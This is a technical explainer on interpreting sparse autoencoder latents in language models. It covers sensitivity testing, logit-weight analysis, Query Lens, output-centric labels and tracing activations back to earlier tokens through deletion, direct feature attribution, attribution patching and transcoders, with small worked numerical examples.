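Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, partly because it is hard to collect text about a concept without bias. Texts written on request about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, would probably include too many descriptions of its towers and too few traffic reports. Sensitivity is also hard to measure when a latent is narrower than its label, and this problem gets worse as concepts become more abstract.

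"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports a basic check of its Golden Gate Bridge latent, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. The latent was active on every sentence and had the highest average activation of any latent each time. This is good evidence that the latent isn't tied to the English words, but weak evidence of sensitivity, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is a very clear example of its subject.

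Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, searched for the concepts in existing text, so the language model only had to recognise a concept rather than write texts about it. For each of the four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the latent was active on any token of the highly rated snippets. This test is generous, because a latent that was active on just one token of every relevant snippet would have a sensitivity of 100%.

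The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare a subject for the search to find enough snippets. The other three latents did not activate on most of the snippets about their concepts. The brain sciences latent did not activate on a passage with a relevance rating of 10, about the proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The latent for monuments and tourist attractions did not activate on a passage about Angkor Wat.

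The label may partly explain the results for brain sciences. The strongest examples that Templeton and colleagues printed for this latent mostly show people recommending books on the brain or asking whether to study neuroscience. A latent that represents that kind of conversation would probably not be active on a research abstract about nerve fibres.

Turner and colleagues also counted how many of the highly rated snippets activated each of the other latents in the dictionary. For every concept, some were more sensitive than the one the earlier study had highlighted. One, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, was active in every snippet rated 9 or more. But sensitive latents were often less specific. The most sensitive one for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain. The researchers also found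 latents that responded to examples the original ones missed, such as one that tended to be active near the word "brain". They concluded that one latent's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole SAE represents a concept.

### Testing a latent without a label

When a latent misses text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the latent is unreliable. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two cases in which the label was too broad. Neuronpedia's label for one latent was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit it did not activate the latent at all. The latent actually responds to the programming language Dart, particularly to certain objects in Dart code, and texts written from that narrower label activated it strongly. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs, and texts written to fit that label also failed to activate it. That latent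 responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested sensitivity without using a label. They ran 2 million tokens through the model and collected 15 excerpts that activated each latent. They took the ten strongest and drew the other five at random, favouring larger activations. Each excerpt contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They marked the activating tokens and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write new texts that kept whatever the examples had in common and varied only in the ways the examples did. Sensitivity was the fraction of ten new texts that activated the latent. When they added an automatic label to the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

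The method can't handle every latent. Tian and colleagues needed 15 examples of each latent from 2 million tokens, which excludes rare ones. Many latents were also inactive on their own excerpts without the surrounding text, so the researchers kept only latents that stayed active on at least 90% of their excerpts. Otherwise, a latent that needed a long context would have looked insensitive only because the generated texts were short.

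This filtering excluded 35% of latents on average in a set of SAEs with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. In Gemma Scope, a larger collection that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, it excluded 51% in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in SAEs with a million. In the set of smaller SAEs, the 90% rule raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The published figures therefore describe fairly common latents that respond to short stretches of text, and the sensitivity of the rest is mostly unknown.

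Tian and colleagues looked most closely at a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. They sampled 10,000, of which 2,061 passed the filters, and most of these had high sensitivity. The correlation between sensitivity and an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a label, was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

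About 6% of the latents that looked most interpretable missed at least half of the texts that resembled their own examples. Some of these 82 latents may have scored this low by chance, because each score rests on only ten texts. A latent that is active on 70% of such texts has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or lower. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores. Still, the usual interpretability scores picked out mostly sensitive latents, at least among the fifth of the sample that passed the filters.

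A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people judge 102 texts without knowing where each one came from. For each text, the judges saw several genuine examples for one latent and rated how closely the new text resembled them. Of the texts, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, 24 were genuine examples, and 16 were generated for a different latent. All the latents had high interpretability scores.

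The judges rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, and rated only one failed text as unrelated. They weren't simply generous, since they gave all 16 texts for other latents one of the two lowest ratings. Most of the failures were therefore real by a human reader's standard, though at least one author helped with the annotation and the numbers are small.

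Human readers may also overlook something in a text that affects whether the latent activates. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that was supposed to activate the latent, and these texts were more likely to fail to activate it. Eight latents had an interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues thought three of them might have scored zero because the generated texts began with the target words.

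### Dictionary size and the active budget

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as the number of latents in an SAE grows. In Gemma Scope, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained when they adjusted for how often latents were active, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested. Among SAEs of the same size, those with more latents active at once had higher sensitivity. Feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate on cases that a more specific latent represents instead, is known to lower sensitivity, but they didn't measure how much of the decline it explains.

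Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) complicated this result in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a study of TopK SAEs, which keep the k latents with the highest scores on each input and set the rest to zero. They defined sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with every combination of three widths and three values of k. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the SAEs reconstructed the model's activations more accurately. Increasing the width from 3,072 to 12,288 changed sensitivity by less than two percentage points.

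Tian and colleagues found that width mattered and that SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity, not lower, but the two studies measured different things. The latents that Huang and colleagues called rare were active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors, which would be very frequent for a latent in a dictionary of a million. They excluded anything rarer from their averages. They also averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, whereas Tian and colleagues looked at single tokens. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B, with k fixed at 64, widening the dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents did reduce sensitivity slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. The evidence that larger dictionaries have less sensitive latents is still fairly good, but the effect of the number of active latents seems to depend on the SAE and the test.

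The study is more useful for explaining how a latent can miss a text. In a TopK SAE, a latent becomes inactive if enough others outscore it, even if its own score has hardly changed. Paraphrasing deactivated 94% of the latents closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. In one case where the SAE kept 128 latents, a rare latent ranked 128th on the original text and 155th on the paraphrase. An interpreter who finds a missed text can look up the latent's score and rank before the cut-off is applied. A rank just below the cut-off suggests that other latents crowded it out, and a very low rank suggests that the latent doesn't detect what its label describes.

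Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a term to the training objective that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their nearest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On texts they had not used to design the fix, this raised the sensitivity of rare GPT-2 latents from 0.467 to 0.555. It made no real difference on Gemma 2 9B.

Some latents represent wording rather than meaning, so a latent that doesn't activate on a paraphrase isn't always faulty. For example, a latent for the word "Hates" in film titles shouldn't activate if a paraphrase changes the word to "Despises".

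## What do the decoder weights say about a latent's effect on the output?

Specificity and sensitivity concern when a latent is active, but a label also implies something about the latent's effect on the model's output, which depends on the decoder vector. Researchers can get a first estimate of this effect without running the model on any text. They multiply the decoder vector by the model's unembedding matrix, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the latent's logit weights.

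### From the decoder vector to the vocabulary

A language model's last step is also a matrix multiplication. Its output matrix U, or unembedding matrix, holds one vector u for each token. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of u with the final residual stream vector, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(its logit) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

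An active latent contributes f × d to the residual stream, where f is its activation and d is its decoder vector. Later layers only add to the stream, so f × d remains one of the terms in the final vector. For a token with unembedding vector u, that term adds f × (u · d) to the logit. The factor u · d doesn't depend on the text and is the latent's logit weight for that token.

Latents trained on MLP activations have decoder vectors with one entry per neuron rather than one per residual stream dimension. An interpreter therefore first multiplies d by the MLP's output matrix, which holds the vector that each neuron writes into the residual stream.

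Normalization is a harder problem. Just before the output matrix, models such as the one Bricken and colleagues studied apply layer norm, which subtracts the average of the final vector's entries, divides by their spread and rescales each entry by a learned number. The spread depends on everything in the vector, so a latent's contribution to a logit isn't really fixed. They approximated the scaling with constants, which gives

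logit weights = d × W × π × L × U

where W is the MLP's output matrix, π removes the average and L is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors. Liu and Deng instead normalize each decoder vector by itself, which is also an approximation. Dividing a vector by a single number leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, but it changes the size of the weights. A weight of 0.8 on one dashboard may therefore mean something different from 0.8 on another.

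### A four-token vocabulary

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, a residual stream of length three, and no normalization. A latent has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). On one text, the latent's activation is 2, and the fifth column shows the logits from the rest of the model.

| Token | Output vector | Logit weight | Weight minus median | Logit without the latent | Probability without | Probability with |
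|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| levee | (1, 3, 0.5) | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.6% | 45.3% |
| river | (2, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| the | (1, 0.5, 2) | 1.0 | −0.1 | 4 | 86.2% | 45.3% |
| piano | (0, 1, −1) | 0.8 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The weight for "levee" is 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.0. All four weights are positive, but the latent can't make all four tokens more likely. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same and only the differences between the weights matter. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift the weights so that the median token has a weight of zero. Both columns of weights in the table give the same final probabilities.

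Even after this shift, a token with a positive weight can become less likely. In the example, the probability of "river" fell because "levee" gained so much more.

### Reading the distribution

A histogram of a latent's logit weights over a real vocabulary, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, usually shows a large bell-shaped mass around zero. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this mass is interference and the model would ideally give nearly all these tokens a weight of exactly zero. When they compared their Arabic latent with its counterpart from a second model, the weights in the central mass were mostly unrelated, but the tokens with large positive weights were largely the same.

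Those separate tokens on the far right, if there are any, are the interesting ones. A dashboard always lists top tokens, even when none stand apart from the rest. If the values for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed a bell curve with no signal, the highest would still be about four standard deviations above the average. An interpreter should therefore look for a group that is clearly separated from the central mass. It also helps to leave out tokens that almost never occur in text, as Bricken and colleagues did.

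One latent on Neuronpedia, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B, has "based" (0.77), "related" (0.70) and "centred" (0.68) as its top tokens. All three words often follow a hyphen, as in "plant-based", so the latent probably helps to predict the second half of a compound. An interpreter could check this in the latent's activating texts. Its lowest tokens are a seemingly unrelated mix of code fragments, ellipses and the word "also", with weights much closer to zero, all near −0.27. Negative lists like this one are common and rarely mean much.

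### Sorting latents by the shape of their weights

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) uses three statistics to describe these histograms for SAE latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation measures how spread out the weights are. Skewness is positive if the longer tail is on the right and negative if it is on the left. Kurtosis measures how thick the tails are and is 3 for a bell curve.

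Kurtosis can reveal a few extreme weights that barely affect the standard deviation. Suppose the weights for 50,000 tokens form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and ten of them are moved to 20. The standard deviation rises only to 1.04, but the kurtosis jumps from 3 to about 30. If the latent instead pushes half the vocabulary up and the other half down, so that the histogram has two humps, the kurtosis falls below 2.

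Bloom and Lin used the statistics to separate four kinds of latent, adapting names that earlier researchers had given to neurons:

| Kind | Shape of the weights | What the latent does |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Low standard deviation, very high kurtosis | Promotes one token or a few, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High positive skewness, moderate standard deviation | Promotes a larger class, such as digits, words in capitals or one form of verb |
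| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis, often two humps | Favours one part of the vocabulary over the rest, by whether a token starts with a space or a capital |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Pushes down a set of tokens |

They were unsure whether suppression latents are really distinct from partition latents, and they didn't give exact boundaries between the kinds or the share of latents in each. The statistics are still useful for latents whose dashboards look meaningless, because ten top tokens are a poor summary of a latent that acts on half the vocabulary. For example, they couldn't tell from the dashboard what latent 4467 did, but when they split the histogram by whether a token begins with a space, the latent clearly promoted tokens without one.

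To find out which class of tokens a latent promotes, researchers borrowed a test that biologists use to check whether a known set of genes is unusually active. The test ranks all tokens by logit weight and goes down the list with a running total, which rises at each token in a chosen set and falls at each token outside it. A high peak means that the set's members are concentrated near the top of the list. In the four-token example, levee and river rank first and second, so the set {levee, river} gives running totals of ½, 1, ½ and 0, with a peak of 1. Piano ranks last, so the set {levee, piano} gives ½, 0, −½ and 0, with a peak of only ½.

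Bloom and Lin tested the 5,000 latents with the highest skewness against sets such as tokens in capitals, types of verb and common first names. The test showed that latent 89 promoted tokens in capitals generally, although its dashboard had suggested only tokens made of a space and two capital letters. The latent's effect on predictions in real text supported the test result.

Other results show that the scores depend heavily on the word sets. The highest-scoring latent promotes verbs ending in "-ing", and its apparent misses, including "Viking" and "String", were errors by the software that sorted the words. Another latent scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs, mostly because the two sets share many words. A latent that seemed to promote boys' names turned out not to be about names. It also promoted titles such as "Mr", pushed down words associated with women, and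 was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his". Because the test can only find sets that someone thought to include, and Bloom and Lin set no threshold for a significant score, the test is better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

### How logit weights can overstate an effect

A latent that promotes a clear group of tokens may still have little influence on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues list three ways this could happen.

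- **The push may be too small.** The effect on a logit is the weight times the activation. If the activation in the four-token example were 0.02 instead of 2, the probability of "levee" would rise only from 1.58% to 1.64%.
- **Other latents may suppress the same tokens.** Suppose that whenever this latent is active, others lower the logit of "levee" by 10. The latent would still make "levee" about 50 times more likely, but its probability would stay below 0.01%.
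- **The approximation to layer norm may be poor.** If the rest of the final vector is twice as large as the approximation assumes, the latent's push on every logit is about half what its weights suggest.

They don't think any of these problems arose for the latents they studied, because setting a latent to zero changed the predictions in the way its logit weights implied. An interpreter can run the same check on a handful of activating texts. However, their model had only one layer, so only normalization came between the latents and the output. In a deeper model, logit weights can also miss most of what a latent does.

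### How many latents have readable weights?

Liu and Deng measured how often latents in SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models have clear logit weights. They counted a latent as "semantic" if the ten tokens it promoted most were spelled alike (as "http" and "HTTPS" are), the model's own vectors for those tokens were similar, and its effect on the top 100 tokens was concentrated on a few of them.

On average, 24.0% of latents passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures depend heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set them at the median score in one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, so half of that layer's latents pass each single test by design. They acknowledge that other cut-offs would change the totals, but found that the pattern across layers stayed much the same.

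The pattern across layers is more informative than the totals. In the Gemma models, the pass rate was high in early layers (44% in layer 5 of the 9B model), lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from near zero in the first layers to over 60% in the last.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma using one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, while Llama uses two separate matrices. An early Gemma latent that detects the word "river" will therefore tend to have a high logit weight for "river", whether or not it makes the model predict that word. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoder vectors with its input matrix, the pass rate was very high in the early layers and negligible after about the first third of the model. The high early rate in Gemma is thus weak evidence that its early latents predict anything. Bloom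 and Lin had the same difficulty with GPT-2 small, which also uses one matrix. One of their latents promoted girls' names and was also active on them, especially on the last piece of a name that the tokenizer had split, such as the "ole" in "Carole". They couldn't tell whether it was predicting names or recognising them.

Many of the latents that fail the three tests have measurable effects elsewhere in the model. Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each latent could steer the next layer's attention heads, and classed 54% of the latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B as "query specialists". For each of these, they calculated that at least one head would direct more than 95% of the attention from that latent to ten others. Setting some of these latents to zero on real text typically changed the head's attention pattern about 100 times as much as removing another latent that was active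 on the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length.

### Effects that pass through later layers

Logit weights capture only a latent's direct effect, the part that travels unchanged from its layer to the output. Later attention and MLP blocks also read the latent's contribution from the residual stream, which changes what they write. Logit weights miss these indirect effects, so they are least reliable in early layers, which have the most computation after them.

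Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, show exactly what logit weights leave out. For each later block, let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the block's input changes what it writes. The block passes its input along and adds its own response, so a small change v becomes v + Jv, or (I + J)v, where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. With two blocks after the latent, the full effect on the logits for each unit of activation is approximately

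U × (I + J₂)(I + J₁) × d = U × (I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁) × d

Logit weights keep only the identity term I, which is the direct path from the latent to the output. With two later blocks, the other terms are the paths through the first block, the second block, and both in turn. A latent in layer 1 of a 12-layer model has 22 attention and MLP blocks after it, so the expansion has 2²², or about 4.2 million, terms. Most of them may be tiny, but the direct path is not guaranteed to be the largest.

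In the four-token model, a latent's direct and total effects on the output can differ. Suppose an early latent has the decoder (0, 0, 1). Its logit weights are 0.5 for "levee", 1 for "river", 2 for "the" and −1 for "piano", so it seems to promote "the". If one later block adds (1.2, 1.6, 0) for each unit along the third coordinate, the total contribution is (1.2, 1.6, 1). The logit weights become 6.5, 3.4, 4.0 and 0.6, so the latent mainly promotes "levee".

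Query Lens includes all the terms, so it scores tokens by a latent's total effect rather than its direct effect. A second version works backwards from the encoder vector to the input to find which tokens would raise the latent's activation most. For one layer-1 latent, ordinary logit weights gave word fragments such as "anwhile" and "theless". Query Lens gave "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", which Lee and colleagues summarize as travel documentary filmmaking. They tested the method on latents from GPT-2 small, two Gemma 3 models and a Qwen model, and found that it produced coherent tokens for latents whose ordinary logit weights were unreadable.

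The J matrices depend on the text the model is processing, so the result is no longer a fixed property of the weights, and an interpreter has to choose reference texts. The method also describes small changes in activation. Setting a latent to zero can be a large change, and its effect can differ from the method's prediction when later blocks respond nonlinearly.

### When the input and output sides disagree

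Liu and Deng argue that the labels language models write from activating texts are often too broad and can't specify what a latent does to the model. Suppose such a label is "scientific terminology", but the latent's logit weights favour the word "among". Both descriptions may be partly true, because research writing is full of phrases such as "mortality among patients", so a latent that predicts "among" would often be active in scientific text. But if the latent represents a prediction of "among", it should be active wherever that word is likely to come next, including in a novel, and inactive on most scientific terms. Checking which token follows each activation would help show which description fits better.

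Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two kinds of evidence across thousands of SAE latents and neurons. A language model wrote three labels for each: one from the texts that activate it most strongly, one from the tokens with its highest and lowest logit weights, and one from the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified it on 32 random prompts.

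Researchers tested each label in two ways. On the input side, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. On the output side, the researchers generated a set of texts while amplifying the latent, and did the same for each of two random latents. The label passed if a judge model could use it to pick out the set that came from the labeled latent.

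Labels from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels from output evidence did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that combined all three sources generally beat any single source on both tests. The input test is lenient, since even a slightly higher average counts as a pass, but that doesn't explain why each kind of label did better on the test that matches its evidence. Activating texts and logit weights evidently contain different information.

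A latent's input and output sides can also combine into a meaning that neither shows alone. For example, one latent is active on text about competition in business and finance, and its output side promotes the idea of war. Together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who looked at only one side would choose an accurate but incomplete label.

Differences like this appear to be the norm. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an AI agent that interprets the input and output meanings of latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. Among latents for which the agent found reliable interpretations of both, the two meanings were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. This doesn't mean that 70.7% of the labels were wrong, because two different meanings can be compatible and a label can state both. For example, a latent could be active on flood reports and promote "sandbags".

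A latent is harder to interpret when its activating texts and the tokens it promotes don't fit together. If the top tokens are incoherent, the interpreter learns little from them, especially in an early or middle layer, because the latent may act through later blocks or attention. The label can still describe what activates the latent, but it should make no claim about its effect. If the texts and tokens are each coherent but seem unrelated, the interpreter can set the latent to zero on the activating texts. If the promoted tokens then become less likely, both descriptions are right and the label is missing whatever connects them. If nothing changes, the latent probably has less effect than the logit weights suggest, and the texts are a better guide to what it represents.

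## Which earlier tokens made the latent activate?

The coloured tokens on a dashboard show where a latent is active, but the cause is often earlier in the text. A latent that detects information carried forward by attention heads will be active on tokens that have little to do with its meaning.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a latent in a two-layer model that is active on the words after "Which", such as "pass" and "option" in "Which pass option". These words have little else in common. The latent marks the text as part of a question that began with "Which", and it mainly promotes question marks. When its activation was above 2, the word "Which" explained over 95% of the variance in what the attention heads contributed.

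*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, a latent in Gemma 2 2B that was active on many kinds of things with no clear pattern. The researchers traced which earlier tokens had contributed and found that the text had either mentioned each thing explicitly or marked it with a word such as "the", "this" or "former". The latent responds to a kind of reference, which is almost impossible to see from the highlighted words.

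### Deleting tokens one at a time

The simplest way to look for the cause is to delete an earlier token, rerun the model and record how the latent's activation changes. Researchers did this with some of the first SAE latents in 2023.

Suppose the invented flood-report latent has an activation of 5.0 on "Severn" in "Flood warning for the swollen Severn". Deleting earlier words gives these results:

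| Deleted | Activation on "Severn" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| warning | 5.0 | 0 |
| for | 5.0 | 0 |
| the | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| swollen | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Flood and swollen | 0 | −5.0 |

The latent activates on "Severn" only if "flood" or "swollen" appears earlier. The two words supply the same information, so deleting just one has little effect. An interpreter relying on single deletions might therefore wrongly conclude that the earlier words hardly matter and that the latent simply detects "Severn".

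Deleting one token at a time can also overstate a token's effect. If a latent needs both an opening bracket and a year, deleting either one removes the whole activation, so each seems responsible for all of it. Deleting pairs of tokens reveals both problems, but 100 earlier tokens make 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs its own run of the model.

Deleting a word can also leave ungrammatical text, such as "Flood warning the swollen Severn", and it moves every later word one position earlier. A drop in activation might therefore mean that the model handles broken text differently. Replacing a word keeps the length the same, but the new word has its own meaning. Changing "swollen" to "calm" removes one sign of a flood and adds evidence against one, so it is better to try several replacements. Cutting all the text before some point leaves a natural passage, but many latents stop activating on short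 excerpts for reasons unrelated to any particular word.

### Splitting the activation by head and by token

Kissane and colleagues train SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, where they can calculate each earlier token's contribution directly, without changing the text.

For each token, an attention head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one. These weights, called the attention pattern, add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector v at each position, which holds the information it could copy from there. Its output z is the weighted sum:

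z = A(1) v(1) + A(2) v(2) + …

where A(s) is the weight on position s. The SAE's input is the z vectors of all the heads in a layer, placed end to end. The latent's encoder vector therefore splits into pieces e₁, e₂ and so on, one for each head, and the activation before the ReLU is

e₁ · z₁ + e₂ · z₂ + … + constant

The constant collects the bias terms. Substituting the weighted sum for each z splits every head's share by position. The contribution of position s through head h is

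A_h(s) × ( e_h · v_h(s) )

Direct feature attribution (DFA) measures how much each attention head contributes to the latent from each token position. Summing these contributions over positions gives a score for each head, and summing them over heads gives a score for each earlier token.

Suppose the flood latent belongs to an attention layer with two heads. Head 1 attends to flood words, and head 2 attends mostly to the current word. Each entry below is the attention weight times e · v.

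| Source token | Head 1 | Head 2 | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | −0.2 |
| swollen | 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Severn | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

The contributions sum to 6.0, and adding the constant of −1.0 gives an activation of 5.0. The highlighted word contributes only 0.8 of the 6.0, and the two flood words contribute nearly all the rest.

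DFA gives "swollen" a contribution of 2.7, but deleting the word lowered the activation by only 0.5. Head 1's weights must add up to 1, so without "swollen" its weight on "Flood" rises from 0.45 to 0.82, and that word's contribution rises to 4.9. DFA keeps the weights fixed, so it shows where the information came from in this case, while deletion shows what the model would have done without the word. An interpreter needs both measurements to notice that a text contains a backup, such as "Flood" here.

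DFA can also separate latents that look the same on a dashboard. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found many latents that are active when a token appears for a second time. Some draw on the token's earlier occurrence, so they detect repetition. Others draw on the token that followed the earlier occurrence, so they predict that the sequence will repeat. For example, one latent predicts "board" when the current token appeared earlier in the text followed by "board".

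### Why did the head look there?

DFA treats the attention pattern as fixed, or "frozen". It shows what a head copied from "Flood" but not why the head attended to "Flood", and for some latents the reason for that attention is the interesting part.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". With attention frozen, the analysis showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. The link is real, but it doesn't explain why the model copied "Sally" rather than another word.

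An attention head scores each earlier position against the current one by multiplying the two positions' activation vectors together through a fixed matrix, and these scores set its attention weights. If an SAE expresses both vectors as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a more specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", only in the scoring step of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

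Researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. The method explains each position's attention score separately, but the attention weights depend on how the scores compare, so an interpreter still has to check by hand whether a head attended to one word because another had a low score.

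### Tracing the cause further back

The token that DFA identifies may itself only be passing on information from somewhere else. Kissane and colleagues therefore apply the method recursively:

1. Choose an active latent in an attention layer and use DFA to find the source position that contributed most.
2. Split the residual stream at that position into latents, using a residual stream SAE, and calculate how much each one contributed.
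3. Split each of those latents into contributions from the token itself and from every earlier attention layer and MLP. The residual stream is a running total, so this is a simple sum.
4. Split the contribution of an earlier attention layer into its own SAE latents, choose one, and start again.

Each step is linear as long as the attention patterns and the normalization are frozen.

For example, a latent in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is active at the end of the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". DFA gives 0.52 to "is", 0.31 to "friend" and 0.11 to "Dave". However, tracing back from "is" leads to a layer-2 latent that is active on words that follow "Dave". The model had already copied information about Dave to "is", and a later head read it from there. A single step of DFA would therefore have understated the contribution of "Dave".

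The same example shows a limit of the method. The largest contribution to the residual stream latent they followed at "is" came from the MLP in layer 5, at 3.14, compared with 2.61 for the attention layer that led back to Dave. They couldn't trace the MLP's contribution further back. An MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so its output doesn't split into one share for each input. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and two earlier signals, a and b, both equal 1. The output is 1, but it would be 0 if either signal were missing. Giving each signal half the credit would be arbitrary, and it would be wrong on a text where a is 3 and b is 0.

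### Gradient estimates

Gradients can trace a latent's activation back through the MLPs. The gradient of the activation, measured before the ReLU, is the rate at which it would change if one earlier number in the model's computation changed slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the difference between the number's actual value and its value on an altered text to estimate the effect of swapping one value for the other. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all earlier tokens and latents, so this method takes far less compute than deleting tokens one by one.

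The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole change. This makes it badly wrong when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and one scores 8 higher than the other. The higher-scoring token has an attention weight of 0.9997. If an altered text lowers that token's score by 10, its weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is nearly flat at the starting point, so the estimated drop is only 0.003. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a major reason why attribution patching misses important components. Its correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model.

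Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections between model components and found that the estimates were, on average, about twice the actual effects. The fit was also weak, with an R² of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect.

SAE latents may be easier cases. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) estimated how latents in the small model Pythia-70M affect its output, which is the same calculation with a different endpoint. The estimates were accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too small. The experiments used a version that takes more compute, averaging the gradient at ten points between the original and the altered value. In the attention example, this average predicts a drop of 0.93, close to the true 0.88. *When Attribution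 Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a score that flags unreliable estimates, so that researchers need to correct only those, using information about how the gradient itself changes. For a single latent, researchers can usually check the few tokens with the highest estimates by actually replacing them.

### Transcoders

Another option is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, which is easier to trace. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Only a few of its latents are active at a time.

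Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show why this helps. If a latent in an early transcoder has activation f and decoder vector d, its direct contribution to a later latent with encoder vector e on the same token is

f × (d · e)

Only f depends on the text. d · e is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection on every text. With f = 2 and d · e = 0.75, the early latent adds 1.5 to the later one. Gradients through an ordinary MLP don't split into a fixed part and a part that depends on the text. They might show that a latent for Polish surnames mattered on one text, but not whether a latent for English surnames would have had the same effect on another.

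Replacing d with a token's embedding, the vector the model first assigns to it, gives that token's direct effect on the latent. Dunefsky and colleagues call the resulting list of scores a de-embedding. The top tokens for one early latent were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably detects surname endings, mostly Polish ones.

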